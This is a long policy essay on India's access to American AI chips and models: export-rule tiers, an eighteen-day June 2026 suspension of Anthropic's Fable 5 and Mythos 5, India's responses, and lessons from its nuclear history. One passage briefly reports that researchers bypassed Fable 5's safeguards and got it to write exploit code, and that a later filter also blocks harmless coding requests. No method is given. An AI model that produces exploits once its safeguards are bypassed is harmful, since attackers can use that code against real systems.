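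A buyer in the middle group had several ways to get chips. Sahu and Rao (2025) describe India's options in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*, an analysis for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. The rule measured chips by processing power, so the limits below are in Nvidia H100 equivalents. A company that chose Nvidia's newer B200, which is more than twice as powerful, could get fewer than half as many chips.

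| Route | Limit, in H100 equivalents | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| National validated end user | 100,000 per company in 2025, rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027 | American security standards and no reliance on Chinese suppliers |
| One-time licence | 50,000 for the whole country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if India signed an agreement with the United States | First come, first served |
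| Small-order exemption | 1,700 per company per year | Work well below the frontier, such as drug discovery |

A validation scheme from 2007 also existed, but Sahu and Rao could not tell whether it still mattered for India. Separately, American cloud companies could place no more than 7 percent of their worldwide AI capacity in any one country in the middle group, according to Business Today (2026).

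These limits looked generous at the time. The largest publicly known AI cluster, at Elon Musk's xAI, had about 100,000 H100s, and the IndiaAI Mission was planning for 10,000 chips. *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) repeated the *Financial Express*'s view that a cap of 50,000 would therefore not affect India. That view was soon outdated, because the Mission's pool had reached 38,000 by early 2026. Sunil Gupta, who runs the data-centre company Yotta, told Business Today that India was importing 20,000 to 25,000 high-end GPUs a year. At that rate, it would import 60,000 to 75,000 in three years, more than the basic national limit but less than the limit with an agreement.

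Under the rule, a single validated company could have had 320,000 GPUs by 2027. If Washington had refused to validate any Indian company, India would have been limited to about 50,000 nationwide, the figure a KPMG partner gave Business Today as the rule's effective cap on the country. With 320,000 H100s, a company would have needed about nine months to complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of a frontier run today. The middle group's allowance was enough to use AI widely and train good models, but it would have kept an Indian laboratory well behind the leaders.

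India might have found the conditions harder to accept than the numerical limits, because a government that prizes strategic autonomy would have had to accept limits on its choice of partners in return for chips. Sahu and Rao expected Washington to want assurances from New Delhi on cybersecurity and foreign policy before it validated anyone, and they expected that re-exporting chips to Russia could bring tighter limits. They also warned that it would be expensive to switch data centres built to American requirements to Chinese hardware such as Huawei's later.

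Indian industry complained about the caps without calling for refusal. Ashok Chandak, president of the India Electronics and Semiconductor Association, said they "would soon become a deterrent", according to India Seatrade News. Outlook Business expected trouble for Reliance, which was planning a one-gigawatt AI data centre with Nvidia, and for providers such as Tata Communications and Yotta. Sahu and Rao advised the government to bargain: it should seek validation for strategic projects, negotiate for more through its existing technology talks with Washington, and support open chip designs in the long run. The government never had to decide whether to take this advice, because the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply and Donald Trump's administration dropped the rule just before that period ended.

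### Chip exports to India now

The Commerce Department announced in a May 2025 press release that it would not enforce the rule, would formally repeal it and would write a replacement. It had not issued one by June 2026, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt's *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

The GAO, Congress's audit office, then concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury therefore considers the Diffusion Rule still legally in effect. The practical effect is small because, as Rosenbaum and Levitt point out, the GAO cannot make the department enforce anything. But if Pillsbury is right, India's chip supply depends on one administration's choice not to enforce an existing rule,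 and a later administration could reverse that choice faster than it could write a new rule.

In February 2026 India faced no American export restrictions on advanced AI chips, as Business Today reported. But on 31 May the Commerce Department confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another embargoed country, wherever the buyer operates. An exporter would therefore need a licence to supply a Chinese-owned data centre in Mumbai, but not an Indian-owned one.

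American policy could easily have been different. In March 2026 the department withdrew a draft regulation that would have required American approval to ship AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official described the draft as preliminary.

In a joint statement on an interim trade deal that February, India and the United States spoke of "significantly increasing trade in technology products, including GPUs". An analyst at the research firm TechInsights told Business Today that this suggested stable policy but was not a legal commitment. The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) judged that Trump was "effectively upgrading India" through closer cooperation, but this also shows how much India's rank depends on who is the US president.

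Chip companies are starting to sort customers too. Nvidia has reportedly drawn up a list of approved buyers in parts of Asia to stop chips from reaching China through intermediaries (Singal, 2026, *New rules of AI chip access*). The checks focus on Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Analysts told Singal that Indian buyers should expect slower purchases and more paperwork, mostly for start-ups. They said the IndiaAI Mission would probably be little affected, because the government can easily show where its chips are and who uses them.

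### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defence against cyberattacks. Three days later, the company received an export-control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone, while its older models remained available.

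The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company gave a fuller explanation at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

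Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and the results unremarkable, because less capable models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It argued that if the government recalled every model over a finding this small, almost nobody could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look minor.

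Access came back in stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), and Anthropic restored it to a set of American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised American officials expanded early access to future models and significant computing power for joint research.

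Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Axios described an ad hoc system in which the government's role before a release was still unsettled. That same month, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners because the government had asked it to, Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lifting the Anthropic order therefore did not end the government's involvement in AI releases.

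### How India responded

Indian business leaders reacted within a day. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wrote, "Technology is the ultimate weapon," in posts covered by Business Today's *'Ultimate weapon...'* (2026). He said the order was a wake-up call for countries that depend on foreign platforms. Others used it to argue for Indian models or a large public fund.

The alarm was about the future, because the cut-off had done little damage so far. The Hindu BusinessLine's *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI* (2026) reported no direct impact in India on 13 June. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. India has not yet faced a cut-off after a year of use, which would be a much harder test.

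News emerged on 15 June that the government had turned to NITI Aayog for its review of India's AI strategy. Rakshit Kumar, citing a report in *The Economic Times* that relied on an unnamed source, wrote that officials wanted AI infrastructure under domestic control, to limit the effect of any future restrictions, and a workforce able to develop and run AI independently. Three days later, Outlook Business quoted Abhay Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, as saying the episode "only reinforces that India will have to become self-reliant". He admitted that India lagged in hardware, and he saw its main advantage in using AI on a very large scale. NITI Aayog does not appear to have published any recommendations since.

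India then took the matter to Washington, where S. Krishnan, the technology ministry's top civil servant, was attending a summit of Pax Silica. India had joined the initiative in February. On 24 June he and K. Nagaraj Naidu of the foreign ministry met Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of it. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," Krishnan said afterwards, as Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout of Advanced AI* reported. Neither Krishnan nor Karandikar publicly threatened to retaliate or to leave Pax Silica. India asked for better treatment inside the American system and started planning in case it didn't get it. This again looks like bargaining, although the stakes were too low to show how India would respond to a lasting exclusion.

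### What Washington promised

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, Krishnan told the *South China Morning Post* that American officials had mentioned that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*). "I think that was an assurance," he added.

Krishnan did not say which official had made the promise. He had met Helberg, who works for the State Department, but the Commerce Department imposed the controls and later lifted them. Helberg did not repeat the promise when he spoke to ANI. According to Open Magazine, he called the talks "very sensitive national security discussions" and described a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. Krishnan's account may well be accurate, but the public evidence for the promise comes from the Indian side.

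Neither government has published a written version of the assurance. The Indian embassy's post about the meeting mentioned semiconductors, AI adoption and critical minerals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Helberg announced that 35 countries had signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity at the summit. Patel (2026) writes in *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* that the signatories supported light regulation, investment and wider access to computing. Patel's summary does not include a promise not to withdraw technology.

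The promise is narrower than the headlines suggested. The words Krishnan quoted cover only technology that India already has, although Seth reported that *future* models would not be cut off. Washington could keep this promise and still deny India the next model. Krishnan said the Americans were considering reviewing models before release. Officials could then limit a model to approved customers from the start, as they did with GPT-5.6, and would seldom need to cut anyone off.

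Krishnan also told ANI that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue", a condition that leaves the United States to decide who counts as trusted and for how long. For example, the first "trusted partners" to get Mythos 5 back were American, although India had asked for that model too.

Chips might fall under "technology" too. But a delivered chip is hard to take back, so India worries about the next order, which a promise covering past deliveries does not protect. It is also unclear what counts as cutting off a model. A supplier could leave India with access to something less useful by retiring the model, raising the price or blocking more kinds of request, as Anthropic did with harmless coding tasks when it restored Fable 5.

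If Washington broke its promise, India would have no written agreement to enforce in court or arbitration. Even a clause in a trade treaty might not help much, because such treaties usually let a government set them aside for national security, the reason Washington gave in June. India could respond politically by slowing trade talks, favouring other suppliers in public contracts or making it harder for American cloud companies to operate. Those measures would hurt American firms that had probably opposed the cut-off. They would also take time, and an Indian bank that had lost its security tools would need a replacement the same day.

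Despite the assurance, Krishnan told reporters in the same conversation that India needed "at least three or four reliable and trusted sources of supply" for a range of technologies. At the New Delhi summit in February, he had already warned against depending on a single source, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future*.

### Making a promise harder to break

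India can reduce its exposure in several ways, some of which need American agreement. The table compares how each would have worked in June with how each would work if Washington refused to release the next model to India at all.

| Measure | In the June cut-off | If Washington withheld the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period of 120 days | Would have outlasted the suspension | No help |
| American model hosted in India | Little help unless India controlled the weights | No help |
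| Stockpiled chips | Useful only with another model to run | Could run or train a substitute |
| Open-weight fallback | Service continues, perhaps at lower quality | The same, with a gap that may grow |
| Several suppliers | Enough, since only two models stopped | Helps if one supplier is outside American control |

A notice period is a small concession, and the Diffusion Rule shows its value. The 120 days before compliance gave companies time to object and a new administration time to change course, whereas Anthropic's customers had no warning. But a government that believes a model is dangerous will not agree to leave it running for four months. A more realistic promise would restrict only the dangerous function. Under Anthropic's eventual fix, an older model answers when the filter blocks a request to Fable 5. India could ask for a similar arrangement in writing, so that an emergency order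 stops a particular use at once and customers keep an earlier model for everything else.

Hosting American models in India would keep sensitive data inside the country, a benefit Michael Kratsios stressed at the February summit, according to The Tribune, but it would not by itself prevent a cut-off. The June order applied to people by nationality, wherever they were, so an American company running a model in Mumbai would have had to obey it. Anthropic announced that Tata Consultancy Services is giving Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Under an order like June's, the company's Indian staff in New Jersey would lose a restricted model along with their colleagues in Chennai. Local hosting protects India from a cut-off only if an Indian operator holds the weights and can run them without a key from the supplier. Companies that fear theft of their best models are unlikely to agree to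 that.

India has the power to buy chips in advance. At Gupta's figure of about $2 billion a year for imports, a two-year reserve would cost $4 billion, roughly four times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget, and the chips would lose much of their value in storage. It makes more sense to install them ahead of demand. India has already done this, almost by accident, because users have not taken up all the computing in the Mission's pool. Owning chips still carries some risk. When the Commerce Department confirmed its rule on Chinese-owned buyers in May, it told legitimate data-centre operators that they could go on using and servicing their chips "until further notice", which implies that Washington considers chips its business even after delivery.

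An open-weight model gives the firmest protection, and India has the hardware to run one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, which sixteen H100s can provide. If the Mission's 45,000 chips were all H100s, they could run about 2,800 copies at once. Preparation is harder, because a hospital or bank has to test the replacement on its own work, connect it to its systems and practise switching over beforehand. Anthropic's tests suggest that the loss of quality may sometimes be small, since Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable 5. But those flaws were simple, so the result is little evidence of how well Kimi K2.7 would do the difficult security work for which India wanted Mythos 5.

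Using several suppliers would have solved most of June's problem. A business could have switched to another American model, or to an older one from Anthropic, the same evening. Contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would protect India if one company failed or faced a narrow order. They would not help against a broader order, and would give little protection in a dispute with Washington, because all three companies answer to the US government. For Krishnan's "three or four" sources to be useful, India would have to count governments rather than companies. At least one supplier would need to be European, Chinese or Indian, with a model good enough for the job.

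The best protection for most Indian users is probably to use an American model for everyday work and keep a tested open-weight model on Indian hardware for emergencies. India can arrange both without anyone's permission, but neither would give it a frontier model that the US government had decided to withhold.

### Is access unsafe, or quickly restored?

The way the order was issued is strong evidence for people who consider American access unsafe. It came without warning or detailed reasons, over a fault that the supplier considered trivial, and applied to every foreigner regardless of their government's relations with Washington. Indian officials had no part in the decision. Four months earlier, India had joined Pax Silica, which Helberg presented as part of a rejection of "weaponised dependency", according to ISAS, but membership did not exempt Indians. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends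 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls. The assurance that followed was oral and contained nothing to stop Washington from holding models back before release.

There is also a case for relying on American access. The suspension lasted eighteen days, older models worked throughout, and Fable 5 returned to Indian users on the same day as to everyone else. Washington had also abandoned the Diffusion Rule before it could limit any Indian purchases, and withdrew the draft on worldwide chip permits within the year. Each time, American companies stood to lose sales abroad. On this view, commercial interest repeatedly moves American policy back towards openness, and the size of India's market strengthens that effect. Anthropic's plan for a laboratory in India is consistent with this view.

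Access did come back quickly, but there is little sign that India's size was the reason. According to Anthropic, the government lifted the controls after the company built a better filter and agreed to closer cooperation. Small countries got Fable 5 back on the same day as India. The cut-off was also too short for Indian customers to put much pressure on anyone.

American users may have mattered more. Because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, it had to cut off American businesses too, which gave the company and the government a pressing reason to settle. That may not happen again. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Once companies have these controls, Washington could cut off Indian users without affecting American customers, and far fewer people in the United States would have an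 urgent reason to end the suspension.

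## What India's nuclear history shows about refusing a lower tier

India has been through a much longer cut-off than the eighteen-day one of June 2026. It refused to sign the NPT in 1968 and tested a nuclear device in 1974, and most of the world's nuclear suppliers gradually stopped dealing with it. In 2008 they made an exception for India, although it had still not signed. An Indian minister who wanted to refuse a lower tier in AI could cite this case as proof that refusal eventually works. The strength of that argument depends on what India already had when it refused and what it lost while it waited.

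### Bhabha and the first unequal controls

In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who founded India's nuclear programme, chaired the first UN conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva. According to the IAEA, the meeting laid the foundation for the agency's launch two years later. Bhabha predicted that nuclear fusion would be supplying useful electricity by 1975, and thought this a conservative forecast, according to Time's *The Atomic Future*. In a speech published by the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru told parliament that a country with few other sources of power needed atomic energy far more than an industrial country like France did.

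The next year, when governments met in New York to write the IAEA's statute, Bhabha attacked its planned safeguards, the accounts and inspections that check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. In *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022), the historian Jayita Sarkar quotes his warning of "an infinite chain of control". If the agency helped with one project, its controls would follow the fissile material into every later use, and only countries that needed help would face them. The IAEA records that at the same conference he claimed an "inalienable right of States" to produce and hold fissile material for power programmes.

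India made its case to Washington in writing in 1960. It objected that nuclear controls applied to less industrial countries, many of them newly free of colonial rule, but not to advanced ones. India said it would look favourably on a system that covered every state, which is roughly what Sundeep Waslekar now wants for AI with his inverted NPT. It also considered controls on reactors and other hardware pointless, because several countries would soon be selling them and a state skilled enough to make a weapon could build its own. British prime minister Harold Macmillan personally asked Nehru to accept safeguards, and Nehru refused in writing.

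Meanwhile, India was acquiring nuclear technology on easy terms. According to Sarkar, the United States supplied, without safeguards, thirty tons of heavy water, which some reactors need. Canada provided a research reactor, CIRUS, in return for a promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. In 1959 Bhabha bought an American company's designs for a plant to extract plutonium from used fuel, and because Indian engineers built the plant themselves, no safeguards applied to it. American officials wanted India's thorium, a potential nuclear fuel, and, after India and China fell out in 1959, a democratic counterweight to Beijing.

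Sarkar calls India's aim "freedom of action". India's nuclear leaders bought from many countries and left it unclear which equipment was for power and which was for weapons. India lost little by objecting to safeguards at this stage, because several suppliers wanted its business and had not yet agreed on a common rule.

### A treaty India had already decided to refuse

China exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. It therefore qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, which required a country to have exploded a device before 1 January 1967. India could join only in the lower tier, with inspectors in all its nuclear facilities.

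In public, India objected that the treaty let the five nuclear powers enlarge their arsenals, set no deadline for disarmament and imposed inspections only on everyone else. The nuclear engineer M.R. Srinivasan, in *Une perspective indienne*, later restated the principle that all countries should give up nuclear weapons, not just some. India also wanted the right to carry out nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as excavation. The United States offered to sell these as a commercial service instead, and India's representative, M.A. Husain, condemned such proposals as "atomic apartheid". People who warn Indians today not to confuse access to AI with ownership make a similar complaint.

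Government papers from April 1968, which A. Vinod Kumar examines in IDSA's *NPT@50*, show more practical motives. Husain advised against proposing amendments, in case this committed India to signing. He privately thought the complaint about existing arsenals was weak, because most governments saw the treaty as a measure against the spread of weapons. He still recommended keeping the complaint to "justify our decision not to sign NPT". He also warned against making too much of the Chinese threat, since the nuclear powers might respond with security guarantees. A committee of senior civil servants suggested voting for better disarmament clauses and then explaining that they did not go far enough. India wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, and no likely amendment would have satisfied it.

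On 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly approved the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by 95 votes to four. India abstained along with twenty other countries, including France, Brazil, Argentina and Spain, according to the IAEA's list. The other twenty have all since joined the treaty.

In 1968, India talked as if it might sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty on better terms, but it intended to refuse. If it has already decided to reject a tiered AI order too, negotiators who try to address its complaints one by one could be wasting their time.

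### The test of 1974

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from the CIRUS reactor. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, leaving Indian engineers to finish a Canadian-designed power reactor alone. The main nuclear exporters began meeting in London the following year to agree on common rules, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

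An American law of 1978 required most buyers of American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including any they had built themselves. The United States stopped supplying fuel to the American-built power station at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and France took over in the early 1980s. The whole Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the American condition in 1992, eighteen years after India's first nuclear test. Until then, India had been able to buy from suppliers that did not require it.

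### The supercomputers

India's struggle to buy an American supercomputer is a closer precedent for AI chips. India wanted the machine to forecast the monsoon, but it could also help design nuclear weapons. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards for the $15 million machine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*.

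India had asked for the XMP-24, a two-processor supercomputer made by the American company Cray. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* reported that the US government considered it too sophisticated and offered a weaker model. In 1987, K. Natwar Singh, a junior foreign minister, defended the smaller XMP-14 in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, saying that it met India's needs and contained the same technology. That autumn, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi wrote to President Ronald Reagan that the supercomputer had acquired a "special symbolic status" and that he hoped for a quick upgrade.

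The sale came with strict conditions. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine stayed under direct American security at a weather centre in New Delhi until 1994, and that Washington barred its use for space and nuclear research. Engineers working on a fighter aircraft tried to use it and had to leave.

A second sale failed. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials argued for two years over how to stop its use for weapons, and India pulled out in December 1992. No one else wanted a computer based on eleven-year-old technology, and by the following March Cray was using the machine to test spare parts in a Wisconsin factory, Stuart Auerbach reported in an article reprinted in Cray History's *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*.

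By then India had its own supercomputers. According to UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, it had begun a national supercomputing programme in 1987, partly because of the delays over the first Cray and partly because it believed its engineers could do the work. They produced the Param in three years for $10 million by linking as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest version, which cost $350,000, was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had failed to get, though far less powerful than Cray's best model. Fourteen customers had bought one, including two research institutes in Russia.

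Both sides in Washington claimed to have been right. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, said India's need to develop its own supercomputer vindicated the policy of making Cray supercomputers hard to buy. Cray's trade director replied that the US government had created a competitor.

The Indian machines also had weaknesses, which people in the industry described to Martin and Raghuram in 1996. Buyers had to write or adapt their own programs for the Param. An engineer who had worked on moving the weather centre's forecasts to it, and had since joined Cray's parent company, said the results were neither exact nor stable. Vijay Bhatkar, who led the Param project, answered that the forecasting program had been written for a Cray. But even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own supercomputer, was planning to buy a Cray for its fastest work. Down To Earth's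 *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) reported that another Indian machine, the Flosolver, was said to match the weather centre's ageing Cray at a fortieth of the price.

American controls weakened as computing became more common. When India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, IBM had already delivered a supercomputer to a centre in Bangalore with Washington's approval, Tech Monitor reported that month. The Indian Institute of Science received American machines despite its links to missile work, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*.

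India managed without the best computers for about a decade because it could build its Param supercomputers from ordinary foreign processors, which exporters did not restrict. In AI, Washington would ration the processors themselves.

### From the 1998 tests to the exception of 2008

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. American law required sanctions, so the United States ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, opposed many World Bank loans and restricted exports to about 200 Indian organisations. Japan froze new aid loans. India's economy still grew by about 6 percent that year, and the country raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad. The American deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott, asked India to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests and to stop producing material for bombs. India did neither,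 and President George W. Bush lifted most of the sanctions in September 2001.

The settlement that followed took more than three years:

1. In July 2005 Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a bargain. Bush would ask Congress and the other suppliers to allow civil nuclear trade with India. Singh would separate civil from military facilities, open the civil ones to the IAEA, maintain the halt on testing that India had declared in 1998, and bring export controls into line with international rules.
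2. In March 2006 India listed 14 of its 22 power reactors, including some under construction, as civil. The other eight and its fast breeder reactors, which can produce plutonium, stayed closed to inspectors. India would decide how to classify any future reactor.
3. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president exempt India from the requirement for safeguards on everything. The exemption would end if India tested again.
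4. In 2007 the two governments agreed the text of a cooperation agreement, which included American promises to help keep Indian reactors supplied with fuel.
5. In July 2008 left-wing parties withdrew their support from Singh's government in protest, and it survived a confidence vote by 275 to 256. The IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement on 1 August.
6. On 6 September the Suppliers Group, which works by consensus, waived its rule for India. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last to give way.
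7. In October Congress approved the cooperation agreement, and the two governments signed it.

India never signed the NPT, and its promise not to test remained voluntary. The foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, repeated it on the eve of the waiver to reassure doubtful members. India remained legally free to test, though its suppliers could stop trading with it if it did. The draft IAEA agreement, printed in Orissa Matters' *INDO-US NUKE DEAL* (2008), promised "due observance of the sovereign rights of India". Unlike the five recognised powers, however, India generally may not withdraw civil facilities from inspection, so it ended up between the treaty's two ranks.

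India later joined three of the four main export-control groups: the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in 2018. It applied to the Suppliers Group in 2016 but is still outside, mainly because China insists that new members must have signed the NPT. As a non-member, India had no vote in 2011 when the group tightened its rules on selling technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and made NPT membership one of the conditions of sale.

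### What India gained and lost

India's main gain from refusing the lower tier was keeping its nuclear weapons, which NPT members in that tier cannot lawfully have. Its neighbors China and Pakistan both have them. After 2008, India could also import uranium for its civil reactors, which had been running at about half capacity for lack of fuel. Canada, the first supplier to cut India off, later signed a contract to sell it uranium.

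The settlement also improved India's standing in other technology trade. In 2018 the United States moved India to the top tier of a licensing scheme for sensitive exports, which was normally reserved for close allies that belonged to all four export-control groups. But the nuclear exception did not entitle India to the top tier for chips, and the American chip rule of January 2025 put it in the middle tier.

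The Suppliers Group's waiver came 40 years after India refused the treaty and 34 years after its first test. In the meantime, restrictions slowed India's nuclear and space programs. In the 1980s India aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000, but it reached less than 3,000, partly because of the embargo and partly because of tight budgets and slow construction. In space, Russia withdrew an offer in 1993, under American pressure, to teach India how to build a powerful type of rocket engine. India did not successfully fly its own until 2014.

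The waiver also failed to produce the boom its supporters had promised. No American company has completed a reactor in India under the 2008 agreement, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident. Parliament replaced that law in December 2025. In *An outdated nuclear debate*, the foreign policy analyst C. Raja Mohan (2024) was still calling for a review of both civil and military nuclear policy sixteen years after the settlement.

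### The argument from precedent

Narendra Modi compared AI to nuclear power in February 2026 without mentioning the NPT, and Kapoor and Zutshi use the precedent only briefly. Spelled out, the argument for refusing a lower tier in AI goes like this:

1. The leading states offered India a permanent lower rank, and it refused.
2. Refusal left India free to develop the technology, and it did.
3. Once India had the bomb, excluding it no longer prevented anything and cost the leaders a useful partner.
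4. They therefore gave India most of the benefits without making it accept the lower rank.
5. AI is similar enough that India could expect the same again.

The history supports the first two steps, but the third is incomplete. Pakistan also refused the NPT, tested weapons two weeks after India in 1998 and wanted a similar agreement, but Washington would not give it one. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed in 2004 to running a black market in nuclear technology, while India had a good record of not spreading its own. India was also a much bigger market and a possible counterweight to China. India needed the bomb to make exclusion futile, but it also needed these advantages to get an exception. The fourth step is right about the benefits but overstates India's rank, since India is subject to permanent inspections and excluded from the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

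Raja Mohan has done the most to connect this history with AI, and he would reject the argument as it stands. In *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (also circulated as *The Bhabha Blueprint*), published in *The Indian Express* around the time of the New Delhi summit, Raja Mohan (2026) urges India to build up its computing, research and skills, to work closely with the United States while keeping ties with others, and to speak about governance from experience. He argues that Bhabha understood that a country has to build capacity before it can shape the rules, and that it needs foreign partners to build it. In his account, India went wrong after Nehru and Bhabha died in the mid-1960s, when it misread nuclear politics and ended up isolated.

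His earlier column, from 2023, was harsher about the years of refusal. According to Civilsdaily's summary, *Why India cannot afford to repeat its nuclear weapons mistakes with AI*, he thought that keeping the nuclear option open without using it had badly harmed India, and he warned against looking for a "third way" in AI. He also repeated a former foreign secretary's recollection that President Kennedy had offered to help India build a bomb before China did. Sarkar found that a State Department planner did propose helping India to test first, in September 1961, but that Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea, so the missed opportunity may never have existed.

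Sarkar's research also complicates this picture of Bhabha. He led the fight against safeguards and acquired the plutonium plant that no inspector could enter. India's bomb and its later isolation both grew partly out of his policy.

The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, who helped negotiate the 2005 bargain as a diplomat, is now close to Raja Mohan's position. He told a technology summit that AI would reshape the global order and make national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). On this reading of the nuclear history, India gets better terms by being capable and useful, and refusal at most gives it more time.

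### How far AI resembles the bomb

When India refused the NPT in 1968, it already had a reactor that could produce plutonium and a plant to extract it. Nehru had shown since late 1955 that he knew the value of being able to make a bomb, according to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*. India has no such head start in frontier AI. It could use its nuclear option within six years of refusing the treaty, but it might never be able to afford the AI option that refusing a lower tier now would protect. The years from 1955 to 1960 may be a better guide, because India acquired its most important nuclear equipment then, while it was still easy to get, as American chips are now.

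Another difference is that private companies own frontier AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology. A reactor kept running after its supplier left, as long as someone provided fuel, but an AI company can stop its service within a day, as happened in June. American companies lobbied hard for the 2008 nuclear agreement because they hoped for reactor orders, and AI companies' interest in sales could help India too. But a long AI embargo would be much harder to endure than the nuclear one, which mainly affected laboratories and power stations. Losing American AI for years would hurt banks, software exporters and millions of ordinary users, who could all complain to their members of parliament. Open-weight models, which have no real nuclear equivalent, would reduce the loss.

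The strongest objection to the argument is the speed of change, which Kapoor and Zutshi also point out. India could wait 31 years for recognition, from its 1974 test to 2005, because its bomb kept its value. No AI model will keep its value that long. Computing equipment can become obsolete during long negotiations, as the unwanted Cray in Wisconsin did. Rapid change also works against the leaders, because their monopolies may be short. A commentary from IMPRI, an Indian research institute, compares American control of Anthropic's Mythos to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, but adds that a Chinese company might match the model within weeks.

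The strongest reason to think the nuclear precedent applies to AI is that Washington still wants to balance China, as it did in 2005, so India remains useful. But a tiered AI order might come from an agreement between Washington and Beijing, in which case China would help decide India's rank. China did not block the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver for India in 2008, when the Americans were pressing hard for it, but it stopped India from joining the group in 2016. If an AI agency also worked by consensus, American support would not be enough to get India in.

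### Did refusal cost more than it won?

Critics of India's nuclear diplomacy can point to South Korea, which ratified the NPT in 1975 and has no nuclear weapons. Raja Mohan notes that China and South Korea entered civil nuclear power much later than India but built competitive industries that now dominate reactor exports to the Global South. At the end of 2025 South Korea had about 26 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, roughly 500 watts per person, while India had less than nine gigawatts, about six watts per person. If the purpose of atomic energy was development, as Nehru told parliament, refusing a lower tier served India badly.

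This comparison is a little unfair, because South Korea had an American alliance to protect it and India had to face China by itself. Indians who think the country needed the bomb may consider decades of restricted trade justified, while those who doubt that it has made India safer would consider them mostly a waste. India does not yet have a comparable security need to train a frontier AI model, although a serious attack on its banks or power grid by a rival's AI could create one. Until then, the economic losses from India's nuclear policy are more relevant to AI than any gain in security.

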